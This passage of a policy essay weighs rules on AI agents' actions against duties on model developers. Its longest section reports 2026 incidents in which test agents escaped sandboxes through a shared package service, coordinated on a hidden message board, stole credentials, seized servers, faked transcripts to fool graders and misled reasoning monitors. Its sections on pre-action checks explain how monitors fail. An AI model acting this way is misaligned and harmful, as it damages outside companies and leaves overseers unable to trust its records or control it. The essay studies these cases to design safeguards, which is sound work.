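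The review would take one person about two working weeks. The check is accurate, but harmless actions outnumber forbidden ones by about 100,000 to one. For the same reason, Sistla and colleagues expect most of Tether's blocks in real use to be false alarms.

Measured error rates can be worse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which an AI model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. At that rate, a million actions would produce about 4,000 false alarms, which would take 333 hours to review at five minutes each. The system also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

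Anthropic could have missed fewer of those 52 dangerous actions by accepting more false alarms. Its first, quick filter missed 6.6% of them but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A second, slower review removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. Ray shows that, with the same information, a check can reduce one kind of error only so far before the other increases. Better information can reduce both kinds of error. After outside testers found weaknesses in auto mode, Anthropic gave the model more facts, such as whether the destination for some code was public, and its miss rate on the testers' attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

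People who review a long series of requests also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous requests, while auto mode caught 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If reviewers of the 1,010 alarms did no better than the average tester, they would stop only one of the 10 forbidden actions. That is probably too pessimistic, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a reviewer would know that software had flagged each request. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But a thousand false alarms are likely to make any reviewer less attentive.

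Claude Code avoids most of this review by returning each refusal to the agent, which then looks for a safer way to do the task. A person gets involved after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This saves time, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that blocking individual unsafe actions does not ensure that the whole task ends safely. Serious refusals still need to be recorded, and someone needs to read those records.

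Checking fewer actions is a more effective remedy. Claude Code lets agents read files and edit the current project without a check by the AI model. If exact rules cleared 95% of the million actions in the example, and all 10 forbidden ones were among the remaining 50,000, the check would raise only about 60 alarms. Reviewing them would take five hours, and the review would be more reliable because one in six alarms would be real.

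### Rules that need judgement

The calculation does not apply to every rule. If an agent may spend $1,000 a day and has spent $900, a program can refuse a $200 payment with no risk of a false alarm, provided the running total is correct, though the refusal may be unwelcome. Ray gives two similar examples. A program needs only arithmetic to enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, and only a record of the withdrawal to enforce a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access.

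Ray's third example is a ban on emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. A program can check the list, but it cannot always tell whether text contains personal data. A sentence about "the patient in bed four" may identify someone to one reader but not to another.

Many business rules are exact enough for software to enforce. Hong and colleagues examined the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks and concluded that software could enforce 74% of them. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks. For example, an airline's software can check whether a passenger has already flown part of a journey before it lets an agent cancel the booking. The 74% figure is encouraging for companies that give agents narrow jobs, but it would probably be lower for a general assistant. The researchers also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and found that 85% did not state requirements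 precisely enough to be verified.

Statutes often contain vague requirements too, such as the duty in Senator Warner's draft to avoid causing the user foreseeable harm. Applying that duty to the takeover email requires understanding the summary, recognising what the supplier could do with it, and estimating the damage to the company. No field in the tool call shows whether the email would cause foreseeable harm. A person could make that judgement, but not for a million actions. A deployer that had to enforce this duty before every action would need software that can interpret text and predict consequences, which in practice means another AI model.

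ACS already allows for this. A deployer can connect an "annotator", which may be an AI model, to a checkpoint. The annotator might rate the email's risk as high, and an exact rule would then block any email with that rating. Microsoft's description of ACS as deterministic is true only in the sense that the same rating always produces the same verdict, because the model may rate the same email differently each time. Sistla and colleagues observed that Claude Code's auto mode could reach different verdicts on the same run. A law that only required "deterministic" checks would still allow this inconsistency.

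Giving the checking model a written rule does not solve the problem. When Sistla and colleagues supplied auto mode with Tether's rules, its false alarms fell from 9.7% to 3.5% of harmless runs, but the share of attacks it caught also fell, from 91.6% to 89.2%. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that general AI models still missed violations when they were given the policy, and that a model trained for the job missed about 8% of them. Compliance with a vague duty therefore depends on how well the checking model is trained, even if the law places no duty on the developer of the agent's own model.

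AI models can also make mistakes when they write exact rules. VIGIL uses a model to translate written instructions into rules that a program can apply. One instruction restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk", and VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single event. When Wang and colleagues asked a model to write a rule against pouring liquids dangerously, it banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Applying these rules exactly would not correct the mistakes in them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on a correct and complete policy. Sistla and colleagues reduce this risk with computer-checked proofs that a set of rules achieves a stated aim, such as keeping secret files inside the company. However, the proofs cannot show that the company labelled the right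 files as secret.

Drafters can replace some vague duties with exact ones. For example, a law could require the user's approval for the first payment above $500 to any new payee, instead of requiring the agent to avoid foreseeable harm when it pays people. This rule would delay some harmless payments and miss some harmful ones, but a bank could apply it without an AI model. The broader duty is still useful afterward, when a court has only one action to consider and can hear evidence about what a prudent person would have done.

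## Testing the rules against the 2026 agent break-ins

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests. Rules on actions are meant to prevent this kind of harm. Most would have helped somewhat here, but many current proposals would not have covered the agents.

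### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified flaw. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, but could install software through a package service that many sandboxes shared. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking.

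The tests began on 7 July. The next day, agents started leaving messages for one another in the package service and used it to reach the internet. On 10 July an agent found 14 login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. On 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

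OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. Their counts are approximate. They had transcripts for just over 90% of the activity on the message board and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them.

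The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. In the same attack, the agents used four accounts on four other online services, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update. They also attacked OpenAI itself and by 19 July controlled one of its research clusters.

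It took a week to establish who was responsible. Hugging Face used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but when the company announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, and its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

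The agents broke in to cheat on the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already worked out the correct flag without using the specified flaw. They believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way, so they searched Hugging Face for information about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

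### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins. Anthropic added a fourth on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. By then, a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious. In all four, an outside firm had built an exercise in which Claude had to find a flag on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

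- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
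- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A Meta spokesperson, quoted on the software developer Willison's blog (2026), blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular, an independent testing company. Irregular had also built the exercises for Anthropic. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026).

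### What each rule would have done

The following table is analysis and does not come from the companies or investigators. It assumes that each rule covers agents during testing.

| Rule | Would it have applied? | Prevented the harm? | Shortened it? | Helped explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Yes, when agents contacted outside systems | No, since an agent with a stolen login need not show its own identifier | Possibly, by leading Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner | Yes |
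| Spending limits | Hardly, since the agents mostly used free services | No | No | No |
| Access limits | Yes | Probably at Anthropic and Meta; at OpenAI only with much stronger isolation | Yes | A little, through records of refused requests |
| Logs | Yes | No | Yes, if staff had read them and acted | Yes, more than any other rule |
| Checks before action | Yes | Probably in most cases, if the operator had used them | Yes | Yes, through records of what the agent proposed |

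An identifier would not have reduced Hugging Face's losses much, because the company had shut the agents out before it needed to know whose they were. It could have helped OpenAI more, because a call from Hugging Face on 13 July might have stopped the agents six days before they took over OpenAI's research cluster.

The agents also had trouble identifying one another, because anyone could post to the message board under another agent's name. At least 19 published cryptographic keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who was legally responsible for the agent.

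Money played almost no part in the break-ins. Mythos 5 needed an email address to upload its package and tried to pay for a phone number to get one. When it could not find any money, it used a free email service, as it would have under a cap on payments. A limit on how long an agent may work could have made more difference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents behind the attack used exceptionally large amounts of computation, and the technical report shows that agents with more computation joined the message board more often. A rule could require a person to review any agent that is still stuck after a set amount of work, though this would also interrupt agents making legitimate progress on hard problems.

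The access rule suggested earlier, that no agent may use credentials nobody gave it, would have made the attack on Hugging Face a clear breach. But a rule does not stop software unless something enforces it. In Anthropic's tests, a firewall around the exercise would have been enough, and the company believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. OpenAI's case was harder to prevent because the sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. OpenAI had also given many agents the same credential for the package service, and in May agents used it to build their first message board. OpenAI withdrew the credential from new tests in early July, but within days the agents found another way to leave messages. OpenAI has since removed the package service from that environment.

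OpenAI had the information to act much earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call said there was no need to stop it. At Anthropic, no one examined the transcripts of the January break-in until August. Both companies already kept logs, so a duty to keep them would have changed nothing, but a duty to review them within a set time, and to pause an agent while someone investigates a serious alert, might have made a difference.

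The agents also tried to falsify their records to deceive the grader they imagined. Some learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all apparently small tests. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with false entries in transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless its monitors use a different record. Hugging Face's log did not depend on OpenAI's sandboxes, which supports requiring a second record from the system an agent enters.

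The evidence of prevention is strongest for checks that run before an agent acts. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer, which customers can use to check an agent's riskier tool calls, on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Anthropic found that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents the company studied in depth, and that its newer blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour. None of these checks was running during the original tests.

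These results probably overstate what the checks would have achieved. The companies were judging their own products afterward, and the agents might have worked around a refusal, as some tried to do when Hugging Face rejected their connections as bot traffic. A monitor that relies on the agent's explanation can also fail. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

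The operator of a hacking test cannot block every attack, but it could let the agent attack the machines in the exercise and block its connections to all others. This requires a list of permitted machines but no judgement about what the agent intends. Anthropic's instructions to Claude did not say which systems were in scope, so the company or its contractor would have had to decide that before using such a check.

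### Agents that nobody had released

All of this assumes the rules would have covered the agents. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the principal, and no customer was involved. Senator Warner's draft bill would not have applied, because no user had authorised the agents to deal with a large platform and the agents did not use the special interface that requires registration. A rule that takes effect when a company offers an agent to consumers would not have covered the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, but the copies in the test ran with reduced safeguards, so a registration based on the commercial version would have described them poorly.

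Laws against unauthorised access already covered the break-ins, since they make no exception for a company testing its own software. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". A prosecution would be difficult without intent or knowledge.

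An action rule can close this gap if its trigger is the act itself. A ban on using credentials that nobody gave the agent applies from the agent's first run, whether in a laboratory or a shop. Duties to take precautions need a different trigger because they must start before anything goes wrong. "Any agent connected to the internet" would be a poor trigger because OpenAI and Anthropic both thought their agents were not connected. "Any agent that can run code" would cover those agents, but also a student's experiment on a laptop. A narrower rule could require precautions for agents that an organisation tests for hacking ability or runs without their usual safeguards.

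Some politicians want to regulate the tests directly. In August, a letter on the Meta incident from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for evaluations of frontier models. These duties would apply to developers before they release anything, which goes further than a rule on what agents may do.

### The sandbox or the model

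Whether rules on actions would be enough depends partly on what caused the break-ins. One explanation is that the operators failed to contain their agents. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar argued that the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about the attacker, and he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. On this view, better isolation and access control would have been enough, and there is no need for the law to regulate how developers train their models.

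Anthropic's incidents fit this explanation well, because the connection to the internet was open and Claude used only basic methods of attack. In July the company said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends). OpenAI's reports also contain evidence for this explanation, including the shared credential, the warnings staff did not act on and the monitors that were not running. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

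The other explanation is that the models were disposed to act this way. OpenAI's agents searched for flaws for days, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and added "peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Only a handful considered alerting a person, and none did. A few agents refused to take part, which suggests that the circumstances did not make the attack inevitable.

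OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and some earned rewards for doing so. They also shared data with other agents without permission more often. Isolation might have contained the results, but would not have removed the tendency.

By September Anthropic had changed its view as well. At first it had accepted Claude's statements that Claude believed it was in a simulation. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original test, but in most reruns it continued the attack. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing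 and had been reckless about harm. TechSpot quotes the company conceding a "failure of operational security" and acknowledging that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

A simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident provides the clearest evidence that the model matters. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The environment was the same, so the difference came from the models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction shows that the setup also matters, since it came from changing the instructions and software around a model. Both explanations are therefore partly right. For a sealed test, isolation is the more dependable remedy, because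 even 30% is far too high a rate for an agent that can reach real companies.

Isolation is much less useful for agents that need outside access to do their work. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately connected it, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison also quotes, points out that personal agents share email, chat services and documents much as OpenAI's agents shared a package service. A company can isolate a hacking test, but not an agent that has to answer email and book hotels. It can limit which accounts the agent opens and check what the agent sends, but within those limits much still depends on how the model behaves when it gets stuck.

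## Deciding what the rules must also require of model developers

The company that trains a model usually has more influence than anyone else over how the model behaves when it gets stuck. Lawmakers can use that influence through model-level enforcement, which means securing compliance through duties on how developers train, test or release models. The term covers four quite different duties, only some of which leave developers almost as free to build general tools as Howard and Perault would like.

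### Four duties on developers

Take a rule that no agent may buy anything without its user's approval, which Operator would have broken when it ordered Fowler's eggs. A legislator who did not trust banks and shops to enforce the rule could add one of these duties on OpenAI:

- *Testing*: measure how often the model buys without asking, and report the result.
- *Company duties*: maintain procedures for finding and fixing such faults in any of its models, and make a senior person responsible for them.
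- *Training*: train the model to ask before it buys.
- *Approval*: keep the model off the market until a regulator is satisfied that it asks.

The list runs from the smallest to the largest departure from the aims of regulating use. A testing duty costs money, but the developer can still release the model and let customers judge the results. Company duties apply before any harm occurs and regardless of what customers do, but they leave product design to the developer and can exempt small firms. They come second only when they are moderate, because a law could also require inspections as strict as those at a nuclear plant.

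A training duty changes the product for every customer, including people who would let an agent buy groceries unattended. Requiring approval is the most restrictive option because nobody can use the model, even for harmless purposes, until an official agrees. The developer then has to answer in advance for what people might do with a general tool, which is what Howard asked California to avoid. A power to block only models that a regulator considers dangerous is less restrictive, because most releases would go ahead without permission.

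Even the lightest duty needs careful drafting. If a model buys something without asking once in every 1,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. The developer would need to run about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it. A law that requires "testing" without saying how much would let a developer run too few tasks to find the fault and report a clean result.

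### Agents that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make a detailed case for a training duty. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and to require people to design agents that obey it. Such an agent would be loyal to its user only within the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its user whenever the benefit seems worth the risk of getting caught.

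The agent that a buyer sent to find a supplier's latest price list got in with a password from an old email. A henchman would do this if detection seemed unlikely, whereas a law-following agent would report that it could not get the list lawfully. Because the buyer may not have intended anything illegal, computer misuse law leaves a gap, which law-following design partly fills.

O'Keefe and colleagues support making people liable for what their agents do, but they doubt that liability is enough. A capable agent's offences may be hard to detect, its role in the harm may be hard to prove, and a company may be unable to pay. Legal immunities also protect government bodies from many lawsuits. They would therefore require agents to pass a test of whether they follow the law before taking on government work where breaking it could seriously threaten life or liberty.

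They are much less sure about private companies. They write that requiring approval for every private agent could seriously restrict innovation and personal liberty, citing an essay by Howard. They suggest that developers might instead disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call law-following agents a "plausibly desirable" technology in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, the report of a later workshop. A legislator who cited this work to support licensing all agents would be going well beyond what it argues.

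An agent that must follow the law also has to work out what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues would start with the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and they accept that an agent might sometimes take a legal risk. Where the law is unclear, the agent could predict how a court would rule, as long as it ignored the possibility of bribing the judge. But courts never rule on many of the rules that bind governments. A single judge whose ruling could change the behaviour of every agent in the country would also have remarkable power, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

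Existing law may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around market manipulation safeguards designed for human traders. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks to Spanish law for a precedent for imposing duties on something that is not a full legal person, and examines the technical limits on building agents that obey the law.

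Action rules would be easier for an agent to apply, because "Do not use a login that nobody gave you" needs far less interpretation than the Computer Misuse Act. Training agents to obey action rules would also make the rules more effective, since an obedient agent would comply even where no bank or gateway was checking. But an agent that understands a rule may still break it. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and most of them attacked anyway. A training duty therefore needs some way to measure what agents do when obeying a rule would keep them from reaching their goal.

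### Agents that developers cannot safely test

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, doubt that tests can measure this in the most capable agents. Their argument begins with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results its developer wants. Suppose such a system aims to maximise its reward and plans over long periods far better than people do. Because people might withhold the reward, the system has a strong incentive to deceive them or remove their control over it, if it gets the opportunity. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues think that long-term planning agents in general have this incentive.

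*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes a dilemma developers face in looking for such behaviour. Testing a dangerous agent on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. In a simulation, the agent may recognise the test and behave well, much as people do at job interviews. It may also behave well until a date when it expects to be in use.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. A ban goes further than an approval duty because it would stop the developer before there was a model to approve. It is also harder to draft, because the drafter has to define "sufficiently capable" in a way that officials can apply before the agent exists. The argument is about agents that plan much better than people, so it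 gives little reason to ban simpler agents, such as one that compares hotels.

Anthropic's tests after the 2026 break-ins show that part of the problem already exists. The newer models recognised that the Mythos 5 incident was simulated, which may have made them look worse than they would be in real use, so test results can mislead in either direction. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that recent models are harder to oversee.

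This weakens the case for approval more than the case for testing. A regulator that approves models would have to rely largely on the same kinds of test as developers, and its approval might lead banks and deployers to relax their own checks. Tests are still useful for finding ordinary faults that occur whether or not the agent is being watched. Operator's weak confirmation step was probably one of these, and OpenAI could have found it by testing the agent on enough shopping tasks.

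### Models that anyone can download

Training duties also become much less effective once a developer releases a model's weights. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to ignore action rules, and the developer cannot recall the copies. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

If downloadable models lag closed ones by six months, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model in January would be available to download by July. Someone who wanted an agent to commit crimes for them could then remove any training that made the downloaded model refuse.

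This is a reason to place duties on developers before release, because nobody can impose them effectively afterwards. A testing duty could require the developer to try to remove the model's safety training and report what the altered model will do. But Congress cannot directly regulate a laboratory in China, so duties on American developers may delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months. That delay can still be valuable if companies use it to repair their software.

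Enforcement points have a clear advantage with downloaded models, because a bank can refuse a payment over the limit whatever model the agent runs on. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the more drastic option of designing AI chips that run only agents certified as law-following. That would in effect impose an approval duty on everyone who uses the hardware, including hobbyists, and it would not affect ordinary chips that people already own.

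### The case against building rules around models

Gardhouse and colleagues think that regulating models misses much of what makes agents dangerous. The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with advanced capabilities, which it judges mainly by the computing power used in training. That amount doesn't change when someone connects an agent built on the model to a new tool or gives it access to a company's accounts.

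As an example of how agents can be unreliable, they cite an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending-machine business. Claude lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic tried again with better models and oversight tools, and a second agent acting as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

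A successful test at Anthropic would therefore have been little evidence of how the system would perform at the newspaper. A spending cap would have worked the same way in both offices, but it would only have limited what the agent spent on the fish. It would not have stopped the agent from giving away the console.

Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to look beyond the model to the tools, permissions and interfaces that determine what an agent can do, and to the contract, tort and financial laws that already govern agents. They also want agents monitored in use, since a report written before release soon goes out of date. Their position is close to the case for action rules, but they do not conclude that the law can ignore developers. A business that deploys an agent cannot manage the risks without timely information and the technical means to monitor or override the agent, and in practice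 the developer must often supply these.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using models as the trigger for legal duties. A law that applies above a certain amount of training computation has to define what counts as training, including whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training data or spent on failed runs. If a model keeps learning after release, every use of it might count as training. The law could instead apply to models that show dangerous tendencies, but developers could then avoid the duties by not looking for them.

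Critics object just as sharply to rules triggered by how an AI system is used. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement. Use rules also come too late for some risks. If training has given a model a tendency to deceive, its users can do little to detect or correct it.

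Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare such companies to banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after shipping it.

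The duties could include regularly disclosing dangerous new capabilities, or appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board. They could also cover risks that have little to do with any particular model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee. If a developer split itself into smaller companies to stay below the threshold, courts could treat them as one company, as they already do in other areas of law.

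### Testing the two positions against each other

Rules on how customers deploy agents would have missed the OpenAI research model involved in the 2026 break-ins, because no customer was using it. OpenAI almost certainly spends enough to meet the $1 billion threshold, so duties on companies could have covered that model and the alerts that OpenAI's staff did not follow up. They could also have required OpenAI to look for the model's tendency to cheat, which it later traced to training and which no bank or platform could have corrected.

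But Irregular, the testing firm that Meta blamed for a configuration mistake, presumably spends far less than $1 billion, so a law with that threshold could reach it only through duties on its clients. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly criticise recent laws in California and New York that apply to large developers, because smaller organisations may also develop or deploy highly capable agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer. This concession is serious because open-weight models make such a spread more likely.

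Combining the two proposals is easier than choosing between them. Company duties suit the few firms that train the most capable models, and action rules can apply to everyone who runs an agent. A small company that deployed a downloaded model would then have no developer duties, but its agents would still have to stay within their limits on spending and access.

Agents can influence one another, which complicates this division. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one of OpenAI's agents treated its peers' attacks as a reason to continue.

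A developer that tests agents one at a time could miss such behaviour, which supports Gardhouse and colleagues' view that risk depends on the setting. A testing duty should therefore cover groups of agents as well as single ones.

Copying would also make action rules harder to enforce. A gateway can block a forbidden payment, but that may not discourage other agents from trying the same thing, and the gateway would then have to catch every later attempt. A deployer can reduce copying by limiting what its agents see of one another's work, though that also makes it harder for them to cooperate. Making agents less ready to copy misconduct is mainly the job of whoever trains the model.

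### Three proposals in Congress

On 4 December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three serious proposals on frontier models that members of Congress had put forward. None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in their other requirements.

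| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Developer duties it adopts | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Not law | Testing, with a power to block | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Not law | Testing and approval | No release of an advanced model without the government's permission |
| SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft | Testing, with a power to block, and company duties | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

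The FRONTIER Act stays closest to the aims of regulating use. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release of 23 July, lists three Republicans and three Democrats as backers of the original version. According to Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. Trahan's revision does not override stronger state laws, and neither do the other two proposals.

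The MONITOR Act departs furthest, because it would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Approval before release would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Earlier, in September's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and said that legislation should require them at all companies.

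The SAFE AI Act draft deals more directly with agents. Under it, evaluators inside a company could learn of a dangerous test while it was still running. Liability for unintended actions would give developers a financial reason to train their agents to obey action rules, without the government specifying how. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which is closer to Bengio and colleagues' proposal than anything in the other two. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and if open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months, they would match today's best closed models well before then.

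A separate draft could matter more to states that want their own action rules, because it would override state AI laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on the bill in September, and that it also included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Depending on its wording, the override could remove a state's cap on agent spending without replacing it with anything similar.

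Any of these laws would need a regulator that can judge the evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues found that senior technical staff at the EU's AI Office earn between $52,000 and $109,000, while METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, offers between $200,000 and $340,000. A shortage of experts would be especially harmful under licensing, because every model would have to wait for review. The White House is relying partly on outside experts, and its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

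### Which action rules need developer duties

An action rule can work without duties on developers if someone outside the model has the facts to recognise a breach and can refuse the action. Without those duties, it works only partly if outsiders can recognise only some breaches or can prove them only afterwards. The rule depends on developers if compliance requires judgement that exact checks cannot supply, or if the developer runs the agent.

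| Action rule | Without developer duties | Who can enforce it | What a developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on payments | Works | The bank or card company | Nothing |
| Narrow permission to use a calendar or database | Works | The company that hosts it | Nothing |
| Registration of whoever is responsible for an agent | Works on platforms that check | The platform | Nothing, unless registration depends on how the model was trained |
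| Human signature on selected contracts | Works if the other party checks | The other party | Nothing |
| Records of actions | Works partly | The deployer, with a second record from a bank or platform | Information about changes to the model and known faults |
| Ban on sending confidential files to outsiders | Works partly | The deployer, if it has graded its files | Reliable behaviour when the grades are missing or wrong |
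| Ban on using credentials that nobody gave the agent | Works partly | The owner of the system, and investigators afterwards | Training and tests to make the agent stop when a system refuses it |
| Ban on copying other agents' misconduct | Depends largely on developers | The deployer, by separating its agents | Training, and tests on groups of agents |
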